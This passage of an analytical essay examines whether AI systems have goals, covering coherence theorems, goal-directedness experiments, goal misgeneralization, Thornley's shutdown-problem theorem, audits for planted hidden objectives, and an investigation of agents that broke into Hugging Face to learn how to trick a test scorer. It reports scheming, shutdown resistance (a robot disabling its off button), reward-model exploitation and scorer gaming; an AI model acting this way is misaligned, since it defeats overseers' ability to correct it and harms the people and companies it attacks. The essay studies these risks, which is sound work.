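This is largest when f is one quarter, which gives growth of 12.5 per cent every two years. Over a long enough time, selection will favour plants whose seeds germinate at that rate. These plants behave as if they knew the odds of rain and maximized the logarithm of their growth. Selection pressure leads to an exact result here because the environment and the score stay the same.

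However, game theorists have proved that every evolutionary process that meets four mild conditions will, in some games, fail to eliminate strategies that do worse than another strategy no matter what the other players do. These strategies survive because the population keeps changing, and the penalty for using them changes with it. Whether performance pressure removes incoherence therefore depends on the game, and the van program would last longest in a market where prices never settled.

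*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves one of the strongest selection theorems for AI. If an agent can pursue many different goals, including goals that take many steps, and does nearly as well as possible on all of them, then its choices contain an accurate model of its surroundings that an outsider can extract.

Suppose a lever opens a door on 70 per cent of pulls. We ask an agent to bring about either of two results in ten pulls, "the door opens at most k times" or "it opens more than k times", and arrange for its first move to show which result it is aiming for. An agent that chooses well will aim for "more than k" when k is 6, because that result has a probability of 0.65, and for "at most k" when k is 7, because that result has a probability of about 0.62. We can infer from where it switches that the lever works about 70 per cent of the time, without looking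 inside the agent. The estimate is more precise when the goals have more steps or the agent makes fewer mistakes. An agent that is good only at single-step goals needn't contain a model of these probabilities.

This is a sharper conclusion than any money pump supports. It needs no axioms about preferences, but its other assumptions are demanding. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A household robot or a language model satisfies none of these conditions exactly. The agent must also be competent at a very wide range of goals, including odd ones about counting how often a door opens.

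The theorem shows that general ability requires knowledge of the world, but someone else supplies the goals. Shah illustrates the difference between ability and having goals with Google Maps, which plans routes very well but has no goal of its own. Kosoy answers that Google Maps was given its map, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own. Kosoy adds that once a system understands the world well enough, it will see that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. That seems true of a system that already has a goal, but it doesn't tell us whether a system that can achieve any goal also has one of its own.

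### Stated preferences and scattered errors

The limit argument predicts that more capable models should be more coherent, and researchers can begin to test this. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested it on the preferences that language models express. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, giving the options in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. They modelled each outcome's utility as an average with some random variation around it, so if a model chooses A over B 84 per cent of the time, A's average is higher by about one standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

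There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so a model could easily give answers that no short list of numbers would fit. The fit was poor for small models. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. Cycles like the van program's became rarer as models got larger, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes formed one. Larger models also valued a lottery at closer to the average of the values they gave its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula requires.

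These results support the limit argument, but the method can't test the axiom that Thornley doubts, because a model that has to pick one of two options can't express a gap. When a model's answer depended on which option came first, Mazeika and colleagues counted it as indifferent. A gap between the egg and the album would also be counted as indifference, and only the test of adding a dollar would tell them apart. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values varied a great deal with the format of the question. A stable utility function that appears under one format may therefore not appear under another. The preferences are also only answers to questions and may not guide what a model does, just as a person can rank 500 charities consistently without giving money to any of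 them.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same tasks and split the errors into *bias*, the part that repeats from run to run, and *variance*, the part that changes. They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its *incoherence*. Suppose two models estimate the temperature of a room that is at 20 degrees. One always estimates 22, so all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other estimates 16 half the time and 24 the other half. Its average is correct, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal should fail like the first model.

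Their tasks included hard multiple-choice science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. On all of them, the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several the larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unwanted goal.

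The measure is a ratio, however, so a larger model can score as more incoherent even though it is less erratic and more accurate. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, which gives a total error of 12 and an incoherence of 0.25. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1 has a total error of only 2, but its incoherence is 0.5. Something close to this happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure, since bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Bias also measures distance from the answer the experimenters wanted, so we can't tell from bias alone whether a model has an aim of its own.

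*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible because they measure different things. The first measures whether a model's answers to many short questions are consistent with one another, and the second measures whether the model behaves the same way when it repeats a long task. A model's answers could become more consistent while its behavior on long tasks becomes less so. The long tasks matter more for the limit argument, because that is where an agent would pursue a goal.

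Optimization pressure removes an incoherence only when the losses from the incoherence outweigh the effort of removing it. A dealer who collects a dollar a day from the van program will soon get someone to fix it. If the circle closes only once in three years, nobody will pay a programmer a thousand dollars to find it. The limit argument is therefore strongest for systems such as chess engines and trading programs, which face one fixed score, billions of trials and opponents who look for their mistakes. Anyone who knows the score can predict much of what these systems do by working out what would maximize it. A general assistant faces graders who want different things on different tasks, and it may lose almost nothing by being inconsistent between tasks. Much stronger systems might lose more, especially if they compete with each other or examine their own choices for waste. Even then, the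 theorems would imply only that such a system wastes little by its own standards.

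## Language models: whether neural networks have goals

An agent could waste nothing by its own standards and still contain nothing that we could identify as its goal. Some philosophers think this is true even of people. Eliminativism is the view that a supposed kind of thing doesn't exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release. Applied to language models, it means that "the model is trying to help" describes nothing real. This view would be wrong if researchers found a state inside the network that functions as a goal. It would also be wrong if they found no such state but did find a real pattern in Dennett's sense, one that makes the model easier to predict.

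The philosopher Paul Churchland made the classic case for eliminativism about people's beliefs and desires in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He treats everyday psychology as a theory with laws. According to one law, someone who wants a result, believes a certain act will bring it about and is able to perform that act will do so, unless he has conflicting wishes or prefers another way. Laws about the pressure and volume of gases have a similar form, and any such law might be false.

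Churchland thinks this theory explains almost nothing about why we sleep, what mental illness is, how infants learn before they can speak, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He also thinks it has hardly improved since Sophocles and doesn't connect with neuroscience, much as alchemy didn't connect with the new chemistry.

Defenders often reply that a belief is whatever plays a certain part in someone's thinking, so brain science can't show that beliefs don't exist. Churchland answers with a story about an alchemist who defends his theory the same way, by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" only means being shiny, melting when heated and combining with other metals. Chemists can no longer refute him, but his theory is no better than before.

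The alchemy story shows that we can't save a theory just by defining its terms by their roles, because the roles also have to help us predict something. Churchland accepts that ordinary people predict each other with remarkable success, but he thinks the alchemists' successes came more from craft knowledge than from their theory. Beliefs and desires are therefore in a better position than spirits of mercury. This suggests testing whether a language model has goals by measuring how much better we can predict it if we suppose that it does.

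### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if a certain kind of neural network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs don't exist. They took no position on whether it is the right model. The networks they discussed are ancestors of those behind today's language models.

Their argument relies on what they call propositional modularity, meaning that ordinary beliefs are separate states that have meanings and can each cause things by themselves. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running, and either fact would show that the butler is lying. If he concludes this, we ordinarily assume that there is an answer to which fact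 he used.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit, so it stored everything it learned in 68 connection strengths and five other adjustable numbers called biases. Each sentence was a row of sixteen ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for the property:

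- Dogs have fur: 11000011 00001111
- Dogs have legs: 11000011 00111100
- Fish have fins: 11110000 00001100

The thirteenth input is on in ten of the sixteen sentences, so the four connections that leave it help to produce ten different answers. Adjusting one of those connections to make the network forget that dogs have fur might disturb the other nine answers. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the differences between the two were spread throughout the network. They concluded that no part of either network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief helped to produce a particular answer.

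They also considered whether a belief could be the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the network's hidden units. They rejected this because such patterns last only a moment, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it. A lasting *tendency* to produce the pattern avoids this objection, but they thought the network's tendencies were too entangled for one to have an effect while another had none, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

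### Two beliefs stored in two numbers

The standard reply is that states can be separate at a higher level of description even when the parts that store them are not. Suppose Clouseau's confidence that the hotel is closed is 6 out of 10, and his confidence that the train isn't running is 2. His brain stores only the sum and the difference of the two:

- Sum: 6 + 2 = 8
- Difference: 6 − 2 = 4

Each stored number depends on both of his beliefs, and neither number is itself a belief. If his confidence about the hotel rises from 6 to 7, the stored numbers change to 9 and 5. A part of his brain that adds the two numbers gets 12 before the change and 14 after it. The sum is always twice his confidence about the hotel, whatever he thinks about the train. This part acts on his belief about the hotel and ignores his belief about the train, so there is a fact about which belief he used.

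Ramsey and colleagues had considered a similar case, in which a word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the rest. They accepted that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

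Critics can now meet part of this challenge. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, one group showed that the network had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions, and another showed that a simple linear formula, like the sum above, could read it out. This is good evidence for separate states that work like beliefs about the board, but it doesn't show that there are similar states for goals.

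A broader reply is that beliefs may exist even if one scientific vocabulary can't describe them. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares them with tables and chairs, which don't cease to exist because a science has no terms for middle-sized objects. This is right, but Churchland could say that the same argument would protect alchemy. To answer him, we need to know whether we can predict more by attributing goals than alchemists could by appealing to mercury spirits.

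### Counting the goals a model might have

The modern dispute is about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses one argument for expecting it in his report *Scheming AIs*. The argument is that a model honestly trying to do its task needs a fairly specific goal, while nearly any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well until it has power. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

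Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network must learn a yes-or-no rule about four switches, which have 16 possible settings. If it is trained on the right answers for ten settings, 2⁶ = 64 rules fit those answers, and only one of them is right about all of the other six. If the 64 rules were equally likely, the network would have less than a 2 per cent chance of learning the right one, but real networks often generalize well.

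They also attack *goal realism*, the view that a goal is a distinct inner state, like the contents of a slot in the network. They prefer *goal reductionism*, on which having a goal is a matter of how a system behaves. A realist can ask which goal training is likely to put in the slot, but for a reductionist the only question is how the trained system will behave, because there is no further set of inner goals to count. Belrose explained in a comment that this was a fallback argument, which anyone who already rejects treating unknown possibilities as equally likely can ignore.

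One reason they doubt the slot is that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separate reusable modules. One commenter replied that this doesn't settle what the trained network will look like inside, since evolution also shaped whole organisms, and they ended up with hearts and livers. He added that goals could be reduced to an inner mechanism instead of to behaviour, and that psychologists had good reasons for giving up behaviourism, the programme of explaining conduct without inner states. Belrose answered that the case for behaviourism is much stronger with AI, because some training methods directly make certain actions more probable and others less so. Those methods do, but only by changing what is inside the network, so this doesn't tell us which inner changes to expect.

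Other commenters objected that we should count the ways of writing each rule instead of the rules themselves, and that a simpler rule can be written in more ways. Suppose each rule is written as a string of 20 bits. The correct rule needs 10 bits, each of the other 63 needs 16, and the remaining bits can be anything. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings give the correct rule, and 63 × 2⁴ = 1,008 give one of the others, so the correct rule's share rises from 1 in 64 to about half.

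This explains why networks might generalize, and it might also revive the argument about goals. A general ability to search for ways of reaching a goal could be more compact than thousands of separate habits, so training might favour it. Belrose thinks networks are biased either against search or towards only harmless kinds of it, and asked for a rigorous definition of "search". The commenter who had defended inner mechanisms agreed that nobody has one yet, and doubted, with low confidence, that general search is the compact solution in current networks. He thinks the criticism of goal realism is mostly correct for language models but wrong for people. So we can't learn much about scheming from counting arguments until someone knows which ways of pursuing goals are simple for a neural network.

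### Clean goals and messy ones

Carlsmith shares some of the doubts about slots. He distinguishes between *clean* and *messy* goal-directedness. In a cleanly goal-directed system, the goal is separate from the knowledge, planning and other skills used to pursue it, so someone could change the goal and the system would use those skills to pursue the new one. In a messy system, goals are mixed up with habits, impulses and skills, so it's hard to say where a goal ends and an ability begins.

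He thinks people are somewhere in between. We can plan an unfamiliar task, but we also take a biscuit without deciding to when we walk past the jar. Training across varied situations should favour explicit planning, while training for speed in familiar ones should favour habits. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts could fail in another market.

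Carlsmith shows how values and abilities can mix by imagining two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. They are equally strong and clever, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals more gently and be horrified by what he sees. A schemer might have the same handicap, so we can't assume that it would do as well in training as a model that simply likes its task. We also can't assume that a tiny adjustment in training would turn an honest model into a schemer. If the model's goals are messy, training might also have to change many of its habits and patterns of attention.

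Carlsmith thinks, though he doesn't press the point, that scheming requires somewhat cleaner goal-directedness than honest work. An assistant might answer questions helpfully mostly from habit, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will serve its goals, and be ready to stop when that calculation changes. His example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to its opponents well enough to win, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to win *because* winning served some long-term plan.

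Messy systems can still be dangerous, and Carlsmith cites humans as evidence. But he lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways that thinking about alignment could be badly wrong. Researchers should ask whether a model's behaviour in new situations will be consistently directed at anything before they ask which goal it has.

### How hard a model tries

Measurements can help with that question, though so far they mostly concern goals that the experimenters supplied. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has to reach a goal it has been given. This is narrower than the usual sense of the term, and closer to what a teacher means by effort. They calculate it as

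goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model would reach 17 if it used all its skill. If it reaches 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres, so its score is 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best, so the score separates trying from ability.

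To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately. In the tower task, the main skill is measuring blocks that are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height, so averaging nine readings of a 9-centimetre block reduces the typical error from about 0.9 centimetres to about 0.3. Another task is to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. A third also requires building the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that an action turns into a random one and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

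The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their full abilities, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of the level predicted from its separate skills.

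The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling over. This is some evidence that a score in one environment can predict behaviour in another, which nobody had tested for the behavioural measures tried on mice and mazes. But all the tasks here involve blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of fields before calling goal-directedness a robust quantity. All eight models are also several generations old.

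They conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly consistent property of a model and distinct from how well it performs. They accept that their score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring early, even though this makes it less accurate. It would then get a low score while pursuing a second goal, brevity, quite steadily. A low score therefore doesn't support eliminativism, because the experimenters may have measured the wrong goal.

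### A map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues tried to get around this limit by also looking inside the model. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in square grids with walls and a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like. For each of 30 combinations of size and openness, they ran the model ten times on each of ten grids.

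Every step the model took in open grids was on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 67 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just repeating a favourite direction. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, it always succeeded. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted steps were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys matter, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt.

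They then trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It often placed the model and the goal in several neighbouring squares at once, but its best guess for each was within two squares of the true position on average, even in the largest grids. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe got 39 per cent of squares right, compared with 76 per cent for the better probe. So if the model stores a map, you couldn't extract it with a formula as simple as Clouseau's sum.

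A map like this could explain some mistakes. Suppose the goal is three squares straight up, but the model places it three up and one to the right. A step to the right is then wrong on the real grid but correct on the model's map. On average, 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

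That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With only four moves available, a slightly wrong map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. The model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 83 per cent). The reconstructed maps fitted better only when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, and allowing more positions makes more moves count as right.

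Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten steps from its activity at one moment. The probe got the next step right 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent of the time just after. Before the reasoning, however, it was better at predicting all of the next five steps, and succeeded 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand tries, though a guesser who knew that paths often continue in the same direction would do better. The researchers suggest that reasoning moves the model's attention from the overall route to the next step.

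The harder test is whether changing the map changes the model's behaviour. The researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This affected the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing one layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. A probe can find information that the model never uses.

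Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's inner states are consistent with interpreting it as goal-directed, and that behaviour alone isn't enough to show what goals a system has. They leave open whether the inner states cause the behaviour. Even if the model's map did steer it, the map would be closer to a belief than to a goal, because a model told to *avoid* the marked square would also need to know where the square was. To find the goal, we would have to find what differs between a model told to reach the square and one told to avoid it when their maps are the same.

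### The network or the character

With a language model, we also have to decide what would have the goals. The same network can write a detective's lines and then the murderer's, and the two characters want opposite things. The helpful assistant that most users meet may be one more character, which developers have trained the network to play nearly all the time.

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known such account, and more recently philosophers such as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have asked when we are entitled to attribute goals to language models. On this approach, the character can have a goal that the network lacks. "The murderer wants to hide the knife" predicts the murderer's next lines well within one conversation, but it predicts almost nothing about the network across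 thousands of conversations. Similarly, if a computer plays chess in the morning and does accounts in the afternoon, we attribute the wish to win to the chess program and not to the machine.

If a harmful goal belongs only to a character, a developer might remove it by changing the instructions or making that character harder to elicit, but a goal that belongs to the network will show up whichever character is speaking. We could look for such network-level goals by giving one network many roles and recording what stays the same. In the grids, for example, we could ask it to play a hurried courier, a bored tourist and a cautious soldier, none of whom has any use for a key. If all three tended to move towards the key, the cause would be the network or something its characters share.

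A network's tendency to move toward keys would count as a goal only if it persisted despite obstacles. For example, the model might go around a wall to reach the key, or take a longer route when someone moved the key further away. The tendency alone wouldn't show that the network wants keys, just as a person who keeps typing an old password doesn't want to use it.

### What would settle the matter

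Suppose a language model has ordered an office's supplies for a year, always from the cheapest supplier. We want to know whether it has the goal of saving money.

A language model that chooses the cheapest supplier would have an inner state representing the goal of a low price if researchers could make a single change to its activity that led it to choose faster suppliers, couriers and flights instead, while leaving its knowledge of prices intact. That would be close to Carlsmith's clean goal-directedness. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B fall well short of this, because the changes that worked were large and concerned where things were rather than the model's goal.

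The goal could also be a real pattern without any such state. Even if nobody can find one place to intervene, "it tries to save money" might correctly predict that the model will use a discount code, accept free paper from another department and look for a new supplier when the old one raises its prices. This description would have to predict the model's behavior better than a list of its habits of about the same length, in situations that neither its training nor the observers had covered. The grid results support a modest claim of this kind. "It is trying to reach the marked square" is a very short description, and it fits most of the model's moves in grids of many shapes. It fits less well when the grid contains a useless key, and the experiments covered only short tasks with a goal in the prompt.

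Elimination would be the right conclusion if the model had always ordered from the first supplier on the list, which happened to be the cheapest, and kept doing so after someone rearranged the list. This failure would refute only the claim that the model wants to save money. Supporting the general view that language models have no goals would require an account of the network, in terms of habits or something stranger, that predicts its behaviour better than any set of goals does and contains nothing that resembles a goal.

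How closely something in a network must resemble a goal to count as one is partly a matter of judgement. Ramsey and colleagues point out that Ptolemy was very wrong about the planets, yet we still accept that the planets he described exist, while we conclude that phlogiston doesn't. They know of no general rule that separates the two kinds of case. If a network turned out to contain thousands of overlapping tendencies that usually favour saving money, some people would say that its goal is messy and others that it has none. Choosing between these descriptions would matter less than being able to predict when the tendencies would stop working together.

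These outcomes call for different safety checks. If goals are inner states, auditors could look inside a model for goals its behavior has never revealed. If they are only patterns in behavior, auditors would need tests varied enough to show where the pattern breaks down. If models have no goals, checking would be harder but still necessary, because a model could still order ten thousand boxes of paper, and its overseers would have to test its habits one by one.

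## Four alignment tasks and the precision each needs

Developers have to check their models now, whether or not anyone has settled what a goal is. They can start by asking what they need the concept for, then choose or revise one that serves that purpose. Philosophers call this *conceptual engineering*. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, David Chalmers defines it as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. He includes both inventing new concepts and repairing old ones, and allows the engineer to keep the old word or pick another.

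Carnap's explication is one kind of conceptual engineering, but conceptual engineering need not aim at exactness or even serve science. In a 2000 essay, the philosopher Sally Haslanger asked what gender and race are and what we want them to be. She proposed defining them by people's social position, because she wanted concepts that would help expose injustice. Sawyer, in *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*, gives this as an example of the method, along with a proposal by Andy Clark and Chalmers to extend the ordinary idea of belief. Departing from a dictionary definition doesn't refute proposals like these, though someone could reject the purpose or show that the new concept serves it badly.

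The philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that any word could have had a slightly different meaning, and that we have no reason to assume we inherited the best one. But he also thinks hardly anyone understands or controls how meanings change, so someone may design a better concept and find that everyone keeps using the old one.

### From mesa-optimizers to misgeneralized goals

Alignment researchers have already replaced one of their concepts in this way, at least in part. *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that runs an internal search, and the worry that it might search for something other than what its training rewarded. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a large network contains such a search. Evan Hubinger, who led that work, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". The worry also seems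 to apply to networks that don't search.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the failure but did not establish whether their networks searched. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles and earns points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

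In *goal misgeneralization*, a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The term came from Rohin Shah and was adopted partly so as to "not depend on a notion of optimization".

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure by what a model does. If we can view its behaviour in some setting as performing a task well, then the behaviour is consistent with the goal of performing that task. The model doesn't need an internal representation of the goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if three things are true in the new setting:

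1. **Ability.** The model could achieve the intended goal, perhaps after a little extra training or a better prompt.
2. **Failure.** Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. **Another goal.** Its behaviour is consistent with some different goal.

For example, they showed a language model called Gopher ten dialogues in which a computer works out sums with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by asking the user for the unknown values. When they asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, and the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but it behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question first.

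Distinguishing failures of goal from failures of ability is useful because they need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works and an estimate of what is rewarding. Improving an inaccurate world model should make the system behave better, but if the reward estimate is wrong, a better world model only helps the system pursue the wrong goal more competently.

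The concept of goal misgeneralization is easier to apply than "mesa-optimizer", but it is still inexact. In CoinRun, the program's behaviour fits both the goal of running right and the goal of reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by building a wall that the character could pass through, and in all 114 trials it kept going right. Their definition also differs from Shah and colleagues' in some cases. If the coin sits on a ledge that the program couldn't quickly learn to reach, and the program runs past it to the end, Langosco and colleagues still count this as goal misgeneralization, because the program acts like an agent and scores badly. Shah and colleagues count it as a failure of ability. Langosco and colleagues test whether a program acts like an agent by comparing agents with devices, as Orseau and colleagues did, but they admit that the calculation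 quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

Shah had objected that nobody can base arguments about AI risk on the intentional stance, yet he and his colleagues write that it inspired their definition of a goal. This is consistent because they use the definition to classify failures that someone has already seen. They say it can't be used to predict which goal training will produce.

### Proving that an agent will not resist shutdown

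Classifying a failure afterwards is much less demanding than proving that it will never happen. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem that Elliott Thornley, the critic of coherence arguments, published in 2024. An agent has a shutdown button, which it can press, leave alone, or prevent anyone from pressing. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, and that it plans by working backwards from the end. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its overall preferences about the results, so it will prevent shutdown if it expects better results from staying on and cause shutdown if it expects better results from being off.

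Thornley's solution is to build agents with the preferential gaps that he had defended against money pumps. Such an agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and someone may switch it off at noon. If it leaves the button alone, it is equally likely to stop at noon with 40 parcels sorted or to work until six and sort 100. If it disables the button, it will lose some time and sort 5 fewer parcels, but the chance of a noon shutdown will fall to 1 per cent.

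- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 parcels
- Disable the button: 0.01 × 35 + 0.99 × 95 = 94.4 parcels

A robot that maximizes the expected number of parcels disables the button. Thornley's robot compares only days of equal length. Disabling the button lowers the count from 40 parcels to 35 on a day that ends at noon, and from 100 to 95 on a day that ends at six. Since the robot has no preference between short and long days, a longer day doesn't make up for these losses, so it leaves the button alone.

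The argument fails if any of its terms is imprecise. If disabling the button used no resources, the robot would have no reason to leave it alone, so we need to know that resisting always uses some. If the robot were indifferent between short and long days, one extra parcel would be enough to make it care about the button. The argument also needs a definition of "shut down". *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too, which matters if the robot has started a copy of itself on another computer.

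Definitions of success also differ in which agents they count as successful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that people can safely turn the agent off, that it neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that it works effectively the rest of the time. In *Human Control*, an agent solves a shutdown problem if the expected utility for humans is not negative. A robot that ignored the off button but only benefited people would meet that criterion alone, but it would fail the requirement not to block its own shutdown. Both definitions are exact enough for a theorem, so a developer has to decide which guarantee she wants.

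It is harder to establish that a real network has the preferences a theorem assumes. Thornley and others have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between short and long runs while doing well in whichever they choose. An agent with a preferential gap could behave like this. But random choices in training don't show that a network has such a gap everywhere, just as reaching the coin in training didn't show that the CoinRun program had learned to pursue coins. If the network later acquires a slight preference for long runs, the theorem will no longer apply to it. Training is likely to produce preferences that are only roughly right, so developers would get more use from a theorem they could use to estimate how much resistance to expect from such preferences.

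### Finding an objective that someone planted

An auditor who examines a finished model can't assume that its preferences satisfy any axioms. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested such audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first gave a language model a bad objective on purpose. Developers often train assistants with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach their model that reward models have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and not just a list of habits.

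Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how its makers had trained it. Three of them uncovered the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

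Marks and colleagues could judge these results without a theory of goals because they knew what they had planted. Police can similarly test a sniffer dog without a theory of smell by hiding a packet in one of fifty suitcases. *AuditBench* (2026) likewise evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

A vague idea of an "objective" can still cause trouble in such a test, since someone has to decide which answers count as correct. A team that reported "it puts chocolate in recipes" would have found only a symptom of the objective. The untrained biases help distinguish the two, because "it does what it thinks reward models like" also predicts how the model will answer questions unrelated to food.

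The larger problem is that the result may not carry over to models in which nobody has planted an objective. An objective that researchers teach through documents may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident, so an auditor who finds planted objectives may miss natural ones, and nobody would learn of the mistake. One planted objective and four teams are also too few to estimate how often audits succeed.

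### Working out why agents did something

After an accident, investigators need to find out why it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that the agents expected to mark their work. The agents wanted to trick it into passing them. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test.

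The investigators relied heavily on about 1,300 transcripts with *chains of thought*, the text a model produces while it works through a problem, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer works. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, or to get credentials and equipment that the group could share.

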